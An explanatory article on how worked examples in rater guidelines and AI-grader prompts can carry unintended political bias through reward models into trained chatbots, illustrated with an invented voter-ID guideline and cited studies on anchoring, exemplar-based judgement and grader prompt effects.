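# Choosing and Mirroring Worked Examples in Rater Guidelines

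## What are worked examples in rater guidelines, and how do they reach a model?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on judgments of their answers. A rater, either a person or a second AI model, scores an answer or compares it with others, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. A language model that rates answers using a written prompt is called an AI grader. Raters follow a rater guideline, a document that combines rules with worked examples, or exemplars. An exemplar consists of a question, an answer, a verdict (the score or preference the answer deserves) and usually the reason for it.

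Guidelines include worked examples because rules leave gaps. A rule against rambling does not define how long is too long, but two scored answers can show this in a few lines. The answers may also differ in ways that nobody meant to teach. If they are about politics, they may favour different sides, and the guideline then carries a political preference that is in none of its rules.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rater instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the firm supplying the raters settle before work begins. Most of these documents stay private. In 2024, OpenAI released the first public draft of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, and said it intended researchers and data labelers to use it as a guideline.

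### Kinds of exemplar

The simplest kind of worked example is a scored sample, which is a single answer shown with its score. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who train models with automatic scoring, recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers in an AI grader's prompt.

A good and bad pair shows two answers to the same question. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec's examples usually take this form. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer begins the plan, and the other opens with ethical questions about the tobacco trade. Because both answer the same question, the reader can attribute the difference in verdict to the answers alone, which they couldn't safely do with two scored samples on different questions.

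Worked examples that fall close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable are useful only if they come with a reason. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the instructions that raters used for final evaluations. Under these instructions, raters should fault an email reply that invents an excuse for missing an event, but accept invented details in an email to Socrates, because the second task implies that the writer will make up a context. Without that reason, the two verdicts would look contradictory.

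A reference response is an answer written to show the standard. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), staff wrote reference responses to about 500 political questions, used them to draft the scoring criteria and then checked an AI grader's scores against them. Even these responses did not earn a perfect score for objectivity. In a sample prompt from the *Graders* guide, the reference response is the whole standard. An answer scores 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. If such a reference leaves out one side's best argument, an answer can lose marks for including it.

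### An invented guideline

The following guideline is invented. It has one rule: "Mark down an answer that repeats the question's loaded wording as fact." Two scored samples illustrate the rule, both about laws requiring voters to show identification. In the United States, Republican politicians mostly support such laws and Democratic politicians mostly oppose them.

In the first example, the question is "Why do they want to steal elections by letting people vote without ID?" The answer begins, "They want to steal elections because looser rules help them win." It gets 2 points out of 7, and the stated reason is that it treats the accusation as fact. In the second, the question is "Why do they want to suppress votes by demanding ID?" The answer is "Supporters of these laws say that they prevent fraud. Opponents say that they keep eligible people from voting." It gets 6 points because it describes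 the dispute and does not address the accusation.

Real users probably write like this, since OpenAI thought it worth testing for. Its 2025 evaluation includes charged questions from both political sides, one about "racist border militarization" and another that begins with the claim that the country "is being invaded".

The rule names no party and no policy, and both verdicts apply it correctly. Yet the low mark goes with the question from the right and the high mark with the question from the left. Four combinations are possible, and the guideline shows two of them:

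| | Answer repeats the loaded wording as fact | Answer describes the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Question from the right ("steal elections") | Shown: 2 out of 7 | Not shown |
| Question from the left ("suppress votes") | Not shown | Shown: 6 out of 7 |

A rater cannot tell from the examples alone whether the first answer lost marks for repeating the accusation or for the side the accusation came from. The rule indicates that the repetition was the fault, but it doesn't specify which words count as loaded. For that, the rater has to return to the examples, where "steal elections" is marked as a fault but "suppress votes" never is. Nothing in the guideline will correct a rater who already regards "voter suppression" as a plain description of these laws.

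Someone who checks only the rules would therefore pass this document, because the rule mentions no sides and reversing them changes nothing. Checking the exemplars one at a time would not help much either, because each verdict is right. The preference lies in how the verdicts are distributed between the sides, which a reader can see only by comparing the exemplars.

This could have happened without anyone intending it. OpenAI includes only a few examples in its Model Spec, which is sensible for readability, but in a short list, praise and criticism can easily divide along political lines by chance. Suppose a guideline has four political examples, two from each side, and its author praises two and marks down two without thinking about sides. Of the six possible praised pairs, two come entirely from one side, so the chance of a perfect split is one in three. With one example from each side,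 one praised and one marked down, the split is certain.

Valence is the political side that a statement, question or instruction favours. A mirrored pair is two worked examples with the same task, quality and verdict but with the political sides reversed. In a valence-swap review, a reader reverses the political sides in the guideline text and checks whether each instruction still seems acceptable.

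### From a human verdict to a model's behaviour

To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors as raters. They wrote instructions for the raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers yield 36.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how well raters would like the answer. It stands in for the raters during the next stage, when the chatbot produces far more answers than people could read. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

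loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer that the rater preferred, y⁻ the one that the rater rejected, r the reward model's score and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. After training, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer the first answer to the second. The rater's reasons play no part in the formula.

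In the last stage, the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, another developer guide, explains that the model generates many answers, gets a numeric reward for each (the reward signal), and gradually shifts so that high-reward answers become more likely.

Some invented figures illustrate what could happen to the voter-ID guideline on this route. Suppose the chatbot can answer each question either by repeating the accusation as fact or by describing the dispute. Raters who have studied the guideline prefer the descriptive answer 90% of the time when the accusation is "steal elections", but only 60% of the time when it is "suppress votes". The log odds are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A reward model that fits these preferences well will subtract about 2.2 points for repeating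 the right's accusation and about 0.4 points for repeating the left's.

The effect of that difference on the chatbot depends on how hard training pushes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective as expected reward minus β times a measure of the chatbot's distance from its starting point. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of the descriptive answer by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. If the chatbot at first repeated each accusation half the time, then with β = 1 it would repeat the right's in 10% of its answers and the left's in 40%. With β = 0.5, which lets it move further, the shares fall to about 1% and 31%, and the ratio between them grows from 4 to about 25. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a real reward model draws on thousands of other comparisons, so these figures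 illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

The InstructGPT work contains one case suggesting that guideline text can affect a model's answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have tended to reward hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They did not test this suspicion by retraining with different instructions, and the case involves a rule, whereas the voter-ID problem involves exemplars. They called for more study of how different instruction sets affect the data and the model.

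Raters also don't simply carry out what they read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) provides experimental evidence that examples influence people who produce training data. It found that patterns in instruction examples reappeared in the questions that crowdworkers wrote. On the model side, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open-source reward models scored left-leaning statements above their right-leaning counterparts, though that result alone does not show that the lean came from anyone's guideline.

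### When an AI grader supplies the reward

An AI grader can replace the human rater without changing the rest of the process. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and two answers and picks the better one, and its choices then train a reward model. A shorter route skips the reward model. The grader reads the guideline and the answer and returns a number, which is used directly as the reward. In the "score model" grader that OpenAI documents, the developer writes the guideline as a prompt, so the grader reads any exemplars in it each time it scores an answer. OpenAI is now withdrawing this product, but the technique is widely used under the name rubric-based reinforcement learning.

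A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the grader's score for answer y on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. They add that a rubric's wording, formatting and even output format can affect the scores. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with a rubric-based reward, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Grading for all 50 training steps cost about $12. A check with a second grader also showed a gain but was inconclusive, so part of the improvement may be specific to the first grader.

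In the voter-ID case, suppose the grader gives 0.9 to a descriptive answer on either question, 0.2 to an answer that repeats "steal elections" and 0.5 to one that repeats "suppress votes". Repeating the first accusation then lowers the chatbot's score by 0.7 and repeating the second lowers it by 0.4, starting with the next update. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. The biases it lists are habits such as favouring long or flattering answers, but a political lean would enter through the same term. When two answers of equal quality favour opposite sides, subtracting one score from the other cancels true quality. Averaging over many such pairs also cancels the noise and leaves the average difference in bias, which is the side gap.

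Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI feedback. He estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. A bias that 40 contractors would have picked up unevenly and argued about in a chat room can affect every score when a single prompt produces them all.

Consistent grading can also be mistaken for fair grading. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested several chatbots with matched requests from opposing political sides. Two AI graders from different companies agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend much on the choice of grader. But both AI graders used the same rubric, so their agreement could not have revealed a bias in it.

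## How does an example change a human rater's judgement?

A human rater who reads the voter-ID guideline sees one rule and two scored answers, and must then give a score from 1 to 7 to answers that match neither example exactly. The examples show the rater how bad a 2 is, how good a 6 is, and what a vague phrase in the rule covers. They can also remind the rater of one part of a long answer while the rater forgets other parts. A rater can also neglect the rule and score a new answer by which example it resembles. Psychologists have studied all of these effects, but with essays, lectures, health risks and drawings of imaginary animals, so applying their results to political answers requires some inference.

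### The ends of the scale

In psychology, an anchor is an example or number that serves as a reference point. Psychologists call it assimilation when a judgement moves towards the anchor and contrast when it moves away. *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) gives an everyday case of contrast, in which a warm day feels cool to someone who steps off a hot, stuffy bus.

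They also describe a 1978 experiment by Marsh and Parducci, in which participants rated the morality of 27 behaviours on a scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very good". The researchers mixed in 29 other behaviours and varied how moral these were. Participants who got the less moral additions rated the same 27 behaviours higher. One explanation is that raters place an extreme example at one end of the scale and then rate everything else closer to the other end.

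Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a rater judges an answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, then gives the worst exemplar a score of 1, the best a 7, and scores other answers linearly between them. If the worst exemplar has a quality of 40 and the best a quality of 90, an answer of quality 60 gets 1 + 6 × (60 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 3.4. If the guideline's author replaces the worst exemplar with one of quality 10, the same answer gets 1 + 6 × (60 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 4.75. If the rater keeps a separate standard for each political side, and only one side's standard includes the exemplar of quality 10, an answer of quality 60 from that side scores 1.35 points higher than an equally good answer from the other.

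Assimilation would instead pull a rater's judgement towards the example. In a 1997 experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, also described by Brewer and Chapman, participants first said whether the Brandenburg Gate was wider or narrower than a given width, or taller or shorter than a given height. They then estimated its width or height. Their estimates moved towards the given figure, and moved further when both questions were about the same dimension. In 2014, a large replication project by Klein and colleagues reproduced the anchoring effect from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995), but not a reported effect of a flag on people's conservatism. There is therefore firmer evidence that an explicit reference point influences an estimate than that a passing political cue influences someone's views.

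In the voter-ID guideline, the 2-point exemplar would lower scores for other answers to accusations from the right under assimilation, but raise them under contrast, because those answers look good beside it. Researchers still dispute when each effect occurs. Extreme anchors seem more likely to produce contrast, since people notice how far the new item is from the anchor. Another explanation is that people who suspect an anchor is influencing them try to correct for it. Marsh and Parducci's participants could hardly have done this, because nothing set the anchors apart from the other items. Exemplars in a guideline are labelled, though, so a rater who thinks the document is unfair to the right might start scoring that side's answers generously. Counting the exemplars on each side can therefore show that a guideline is unbalanced, but not which side benefits.

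Brewer and Chapman's experiment suggests that contrast from a short list of examples is weak and brief. They analysed the answers of 291 students, who rated how likely or how controllable health hazards were, from 0% to 100%. Each student first rated two or eight extreme hazards (the anchors) and then eight moderate ones, such as catching the flu or spraining an ankle. Some students switched dimensions after the anchors.

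Contrast appeared only when there were eight anchors and no switch of dimension. In that combination, students who had started with low anchors rated the first moderate hazard 0.69 standard deviations higher than students who had started with high ones. In the other combinations, the difference averaged 0.12 and was not statistically reliable. The contrast that appeared was small, with a correlation of 0.18, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Brewer and Chapman found no reliable contrast from the second moderate hazard onwards. They suggest that rating the first hazard had given the students a new anchor.

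A rater who reads a guideline in the morning and scores answers until evening is in a similar position, since each scored answer becomes a new point of comparison. The risk is probably greater when the exemplars stay on screen beside every new answer, which would be closer to Marsh and Parducci's procedure, in which the anchors reappeared repeatedly among the items.

### What a vague rule covers

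The word "loaded" in the voter-ID rule is vague. It could mean any phrase that assumes a bad motive, or only one that accuses someone of a crime. Both readings fit the guideline's two examples, since "steal elections" assumes a bad motive and also alleges a crime. But if an answer repeats "suppress votes" as fact, a rater with the broader reading marks it down, while a rater with the narrower reading may let it pass, and both can cite the guideline.

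Examiners score pupils' essays with a rubric and illustrate its score points with sample essays called anchor papers. In an experiment reported in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, Osborn Popp and colleagues (2009) had raters score the same writing samples with the same rubric but two different sets of anchor papers. One set came from the same grade, and the other came from across three grade levels. The ratings differed in both size and rank order.

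For training a chatbot, a change in rank order matters more than a uniform shift in scores. If a change of exemplars lowered every score by one point, the reward model would learn the same thing, because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. A change in rank order changes which answer is preferred, and a vague rule can easily cause this. For example, raters who read "loaded" narrowly might prefer an otherwise excellent answer that repeats "suppress votes" to a dull descriptive one, while raters who read it broadly might prefer the dull one.

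Osborn Popp and colleagues presume that the anchor papers caused the difference. Different groups of raters worked under the two conditions, so one group might have been stricter. The researchers analysed the scores with Rasch models, which estimate the quality of each text while allowing for other influences such as each rater's strictness, and concluded that overall strictness was not the likely cause. A stricter group would also lower scores across the board, which wouldn't by itself change how the essays rank.

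The anchor papers in this experiment came from different ranges of pupils. Similarly, the exemplars in a political guideline could all come from disputes over voting, or they could also cover taxes, guns and immigration. Raters could form different ideas of what "loaded" means depending on that choice, even if each verdict were sound. The experiment provides no evidence on whether the choice would benefit one political side.

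### What the rater remembers

An example can also affect which parts of a performance a rater remembers. The best evidence comes from behaviourally anchored rating scales, which employers use to assess staff. These scales put short descriptions of behaviour beside the points on the scale to show raters what good or bad work looks like.

Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, showed 180 people videotaped lectures and asked them to rate the lecturer. The rating scales included examples of good or bad behavior that viewers had seen on the tapes but that weren't typical of the lecture as a whole. For example, if a generally poor lecturer handled one question well, the scale might describe that moment. The ratings shifted toward the unrepresentative example.

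Half of the participants read the scale before the lecture and half read it afterwards. If the examples worked by directing attention, they should have had more influence on those who read the scale first, but Murphy and Constans found no such difference. They concluded that the examples probably didn't change what people noticed, but may have changed what they recalled when giving a rating. If the two versions of the scale and the two reading orders had equal numbers, each combination had about 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on attention.

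Raters of chatbot answers can check the text in front of them, so they depend less on memory than someone rating a lecture. The effect is more plausible when an answer runs to several pages, or when the rater reads up to nine answers before ranking them, as the InstructGPT raters did. For example, a long and mostly balanced answer about voter ID might repeat "steal elections" as fact in one sentence and "suppress votes" as fact in another. If only the first sentence matches a worked example, a rater thinking back over the answer may recall it more readily and score the whole answer as though it leaned right.

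*Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989) reports two further studies. The researchers altered the examples on one of Murphy and Constans's scales and looked for changes in ratings on other scales, some close in meaning to the altered one and some not. Neither study found that the bias spread, and the researchers concluded that it would have no substantial effect on ratings in organisations.

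Whether that reassurance applies to a guideline depends on how scores are collected. If raters give five separate scores and the developer averages them equally, a one-point error on one scale moves the average by only 0.2. If raters give one overall score, or only say which answer is better, no other scores dilute the error. The InstructGPT raters ranked answers, and raters using the voter-ID guideline give a single number.

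These experiments are old because psychologists largely observed a 30-year moratorium on research into rating formats. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* (Cambon and Steiner, 2015), Landy and Farr called for the moratorium in 1980, after their review found no clear evidence in favour of any one format.

In two experiments by Cambon and Steiner, participants watched seven people on video and rated them. Some rating scales described what a person does, such as always admitting their own mistakes. Others described how people respond to that person, such as going to them for an objective opinion. The scales about other people's responses helped raters tell the seven people apart, while the scales about a person's own conduct helped them separate each person's strengths from their weaknesses.

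The reasons attached to exemplars can differ in the same way. "The answer treats the accusation as fact" describes what the answer does, while "readers on both sides would trust this answer" describes how readers would respond to it. If the results carry over, the first kind of reason would help raters find the fault in an answer, and the second would help them rank answers. The second kind also requires raters to imagine readers on both sides, which a rater who knows few people on one side may do badly. Cambon and Steiner did not study this problem.

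### Judging by similarity

A rater who cannot decide how a rule applies may fall back on comparison and give a new answer the verdict of the exemplar it most resembles. Nosofsky's generalized context model, which dates from 1986, turns this idea into a formula. As *The generalized context model* (2012) summarises it, people store individual examples of a category in memory and classify a new item by its similarity to them. The simplest version of the model has three parts:

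distance = the sum of the differences between two items, each multiplied by a weight

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

chance of "good" = summed similarity to the good exemplars ÷ summed similarity to all exemplars

The weights add up to 1 and represent how much attention the rater pays to each feature. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance increases. Identical items have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1.

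In the voter-ID guideline, we can describe each answer by two features: whether it repeats the loaded wording as fact, and which side, left or right, the question came from. A difference in wording counts for 0.6, a difference in side counts for 0.4, and c = 2. All three values are invented. The good exemplar describes the dispute in reply to a question from the left, and the bad exemplar repeats the accusation in reply to a question from the right.

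Suppose a new answer describes the dispute, again in reply to a question from the left. It matches the good exemplar on both features, so its similarity to that exemplar is 1. It differs from the bad exemplar on both, so the distance is 1 and the similarity is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. The chance that the rater calls the new answer good is 1/(1 + 0.14) ≈ 0.88.

An equally descriptive answer to a question from the right is less likely to be rated "good". It differs from the good exemplar in political side, which gives a distance of 0.4 and a similarity of e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45. It differs from the bad exemplar in wording, which gives a distance of 0.6 and a similarity of e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30. The chance of "good" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) ≈ 0.60. The chance is lower because the answer shares a political side with the bad exemplar, even though the answer itself has no fault.

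The guideline's author can fill the gaps with two more examples. One is a descriptive answer to a question from the right, marked high, and the other is an answer that repeats the left's accusation, marked low. The table shows the chance that a rater calls each kind of answer good under the original guideline, with only the high-marked example added, and with both added.

| New answer | Two original exemplars | Three exemplars (praised answer added) | All four combinations |
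|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the dispute, question from the left | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Describes the dispute, question from the right | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Repeats the accusation, question from the left | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Repeats the accusation, question from the right | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When the guideline includes a good and a bad exemplar from each political side, the two sides get identical treatment. For any new answer, political side contributes the same factor to the good and bad sums, so it cancels. This holds whatever weight the rater puts on side, so the guideline's author doesn't need to know how political the raters are.

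The third exemplar adds the missing praise for one side but not the missing criticism of the other. With it, the gap between the descriptive answers shrinks from 0.28 to 0.09, but a gap of 0.19 remains between the answers that repeat an accusation. Every answer also becomes more likely to pass, because two of the three exemplars are now good.

The complete set of examples makes raters less likely to recognise some good answers. Under the original guideline, they rated a descriptive answer to a question from the left as good with probability 0.88. That probability is now 0.77, although the answer deserves a high mark as much as before. The original log odds of "good" were 2.0, of which wording contributed 1.2 and political side 0.8. Showing all four combinations removes the political contribution and leaves only the 1.2. Raters still judge descriptive answers as a group more accurately, with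 the average chance of a correct verdict rising from 0.74 to 0.77. But their verdicts on good answers to questions from the left become less consistent, and a developer who looked only at those answers would conclude that the new examples had made the raters worse.

A rater who paid no attention to side would avoid the problem. With the full weight on wording, descriptive answers on both sides get 0.88, whether the rater sees the original two exemplars or all four. Stating the reason for a verdict is one way to move attention towards wording, though the model does not predict how well this works.

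The bias in these figures also depends on whether the developer asks raters to compare answers or to score them one at a time. Under the original guideline, a descriptive answer beats one that repeats the accusation by 0.48, whether the question comes from the left (0.88 against 0.40) or the right (0.60 against 0.12). Two answers to the same question share its political side, so the political penalty cancels out when a rater compares them but remains when a rater scores each answer alone.

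This protection fails if raters also read the vague rule unevenly. Suppose a rater sees "steal elections" as fully loaded but "suppress votes" as only half loaded. An answer that repeats "suppress votes" then falls halfway between repeating and describing. Under the two original exemplars, its chance of being rated "good" rises from 0.40 to 0.69. The descriptive answer's advantage falls from 0.48 to 0.19 for questions from the left but stays at 0.48 for questions from the right. Training on these comparisons would discourage answers from repeating the right's accusation more strongly than the left's. An exemplar that marks down "suppress votes" helps by correcting the rater's idea of what counts as loaded, an effect the similarity formula does not include.

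Psychologists disagree about how far people classify things by comparing them with stored examples. Some think people average the members of a category into a typical case, or prototype. Others think people have separate systems for rules and for similarity. Nosofsky and Johansen argue in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a single system based on similarity to examples can account for many results that others had attributed to rules or prototypes.

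For the voter-ID guideline, it makes no difference whether a rater compares answers with examples or with prototypes. With one good example and one bad, each example is its own prototype. With all four combinations, both prototypes are midway between left and right, so political side again cancels out and the chance for a descriptive answer is still 0.77. A pure rule account would give a different result, because a rater who applied a clear rule perfectly would ignore the examples' politics.

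Wills explains in *Models of Categorization* that the models he reviews, including Nosofsky's, concern abstract visual forms in situations where prior knowledge is unlikely to matter much. Raters, however, know a lot about politics before they read a guideline, and may already judge the same conduct differently depending on which side it favours. Nosofsky's model also leaves out contrast, which would push scores away from a nearby exemplar. The model does explain why the political side in an example can affect ratings even when the guideline never mentions sides, but its probabilities should not be used as forecasts.

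### When the rule is clear

Having a rule might remove raters' need to judge by similarity. Allen and Brooks tested a similar idea in experiments published in 1991. They told participants the rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into two categories, then had them sort the drawings.

Allen describes the same line of research in his McMaster University thesis. His participants had an easy additive rule, which counts features (for instance, "at least two of these three"). They practised on one set of drawings and then sorted new ones. Some new animals closely resembled a practice animal from the same category, and others resembled one from the opposite category. Participants were slower and less accurate with the second group, even though the rule classified every animal correctly. Allen took this as a sign that memories of particular practice animals were affecting their answers.

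A rater faces the same difficulty with a descriptive answer to a "steal elections" question. The answer is fine under the rule, but the closest example in subject and vocabulary is the one with 2 points. Allen's results suggest that raters would hesitate over such answers and get more of them wrong, even if they could recite the rule.

The later paper *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* starts from the same idea, that similarity to earlier examples might affect people even when they can rely on a perfect rule. This effect might be strongest for things that look alike but belong to different categories, such as a bird and a bat. Science and mathematics teachers see a version of this when students solve a problem by analogy with one they have seen before and ignore the principle the teacher has explained. The habit is reasonable because things that look alike usually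 do belong together, and a remembered case is quicker to use than a rule.

A rater's work differs from these experiments in two ways, one that would weaken the effect of examples and one that would probably strengthen it. Allen's participants practised classifying the animals, whereas a rater may only read two exemplars once, so the effect would be weaker in a guideline, at least until the rater has scored and remembered enough answers. But unlike Allen's rule, "loaded wording" is neither easy nor complete, and raters who have to interpret a rule probably rely on examples more than people who only have to count features.

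The larger unknown is how much an example's political side affects raters. Allen, Osborn Popp and colleagues, Murphy and Constans, and Brewer and Chapman all worked with non-political material, and none of them varied which side an example favoured. Their experiments make it plausible that raters respond to features of an example that the rule doesn't mention, but they provide no estimate of the weight on side, which the worked figures set at 0.4. If the true weight were 0.1, with 0.9 on wording, the two descriptive answers would get 0.88 and 0.83 under the original guideline, and few developers would notice the gap. If it were 0.6, with 0.4 on wording, they would get 0.88 and 0.40, and raters would reject most of the good answers to questions from the right.

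### When people write new material

The strongest quantitative evidence on instruction examples comes from people who wrote material rather than scored it. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar and colleagues examined 14 benchmarks (sets of test questions for language models). Online workers had written the questions after reading instructions with examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common phrase pattern in the examples and counted how often it occurred in the workers' questions.

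On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the questions collected from workers contained it. For one task, about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions asked "how long". So did 87.6% of the workers' questions in the test data, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration" would have worked as well.

In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. For QUOREF, a reading test about who or what a passage refers to, 36.4% of the examples asked for a name with similar wording, compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. The instructions for these five benchmarks contained relatively many examples, so having more examples did not by itself prevent copying.

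The workers might have written "how long" even without the examples, since it is a natural way to begin a question about duration. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language technology to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the instructions had examples and in 38% when they had none. For QUOREF's "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%.

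The students also used fewer different patterns when they had examples, down from 10 to 4 for the duration task and from 9 to 5 for QUOREF. The 38% without examples confirms that part of the pattern comes from the task itself, and the rise to 68% suggests that examples add to it. Only ten participants wrote five questions each per task, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

Question writers have to create new text and have good reason to imitate the examples they see, whereas raters judge an answer that already exists. The finding therefore applies most directly to people who write reference responses, or who draft new exemplars after reading the old ones. If the first few political exemplars in a guideline all begin with an accusation from the right, later authors may well follow that pattern, and the imbalance would grow as they add more. Parmar and colleagues counted only short,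 repeated word patterns. They expected subtler habits, such as writing style, to add to the bias they had measured, but did not look for political lean.

They also tested how the copied patterns affect language models. They trained a small model, T5-base, only on questions that contained the pattern from the instructions, then tested it on questions with and without that pattern. Across the six benchmarks they tried, T5-base averaged about 52.6 on questions with the pattern and 44.0 on questions without it, on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. The larger T5-large averaged 54.5 and 50. When they trained on all the questions, including those without the pattern, the gap narrowed to about 53 against 48 for T5-base and 54.8 against 53.4 for T5-large.

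## Do examples steer AI graders in the same way?

An AI grader's examples are part of its prompt, so it processes them again with every answer. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, puts the scoring rules first in the grader's prompt, then the format of inputs and outputs, then rating examples. The examples affect the score without changing the model itself because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning.

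With an AI grader, researchers can keep the answers fixed, change only the examples and score everything again. This would be hard to do with people, because they remember what they have read. In experiments of this kind from 2026, the effects ranged from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

### The mix of verdicts

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether a grader's verdicts shift toward the proportion of passes and fails in its examples. Their grader, a small open model called Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about short videos by comparing them with the correct answers. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

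In the first dataset, humans accepted 56.5% of the 200 answers. The table compares the grader's verdicts on those answers with the human verdicts.

| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers the grader accepted | Accepted against the human verdict | Rejected against the human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
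| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The accept-heavy examples raised acceptance to 29.5 points above the human rate, but the reject-heavy examples did not lower it by a similar amount. The second dataset showed the same pattern, with a rise of 19.5 points.

The grader accepts an answer when its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". If examples raise the "yes" score relative to the "no" score by a fixed amount b, the grader will accept every answer it would have rejected by less than b. An equal shift towards "no" makes it reject the answers it would have accepted by less than b. The two effects are the same size only if equal numbers of answers fall within b of the threshold on each side. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader was already biased towards acceptance, so the reject-heavy examples had to overcome that bias first. They did not record the scores for "yes" and "no",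 which would have let them test this explanation.

The result comes from one small model and one accept-heavy set of examples. That set also had a different mix of question types, but this is unlikely to have caused the 30-point jump, because the grader's acceptance rate varied by only about 9 points between types.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts. That would not be enough in a political guideline, because both accepted answers could be to questions from the left and both rejected answers to questions from the right. A grader that relies most on similar examples, as people do under the similarity model, would then see mainly acceptances for the left and rejections for the right. If the one-directional pattern also held within each side, the guideline would make the grader lenient towards the left without making it harsher towards the right. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment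 did not divide the examples this way.

### Scores and rankings

A larger model showed a much smaller effect. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to score four answers to each of 1,753 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They counted how often the best answer got the highest score, treating ties as failures. Without an example, the grader succeeded on 71.7% of questions, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Showing it one good answer with its score raised this to 72.4%, and showing it one bad answer raised it to 73.8%.

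When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, the success rate was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with the bad example. A one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question helped more, adding 3.0 points with single scores and 2.1 points with averaged scores.

Model size may explain part of the difference from Ahmad and colleagues' result, but the two experiments also measured different things. If an example adds one point to all four answers, the best answer still wins, and Lail and Markham's measure stays the same. An acceptance rate, however, rises with any general increase in scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two open models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems under alternative prompts. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rankings correlated above 0.9.

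A general shift in scores matters when a developer sets a pass mark. A shift that depends on which side an answer favours matters even when training compares answers, because two answers to the same question can favour opposite sides.

### Consistent scores can be wrong

Examples can also bring a grader's scores close to human scores without improving its judgement. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 55 scripts of short physics essays out of 100. With only the marking guidance, the models' marks averaged 53.6, while human markers averaged 66.3. When they added five sample scripts with their human marks, chosen from across the range, the models' average rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation of their marks fell from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human markers' 6.1.

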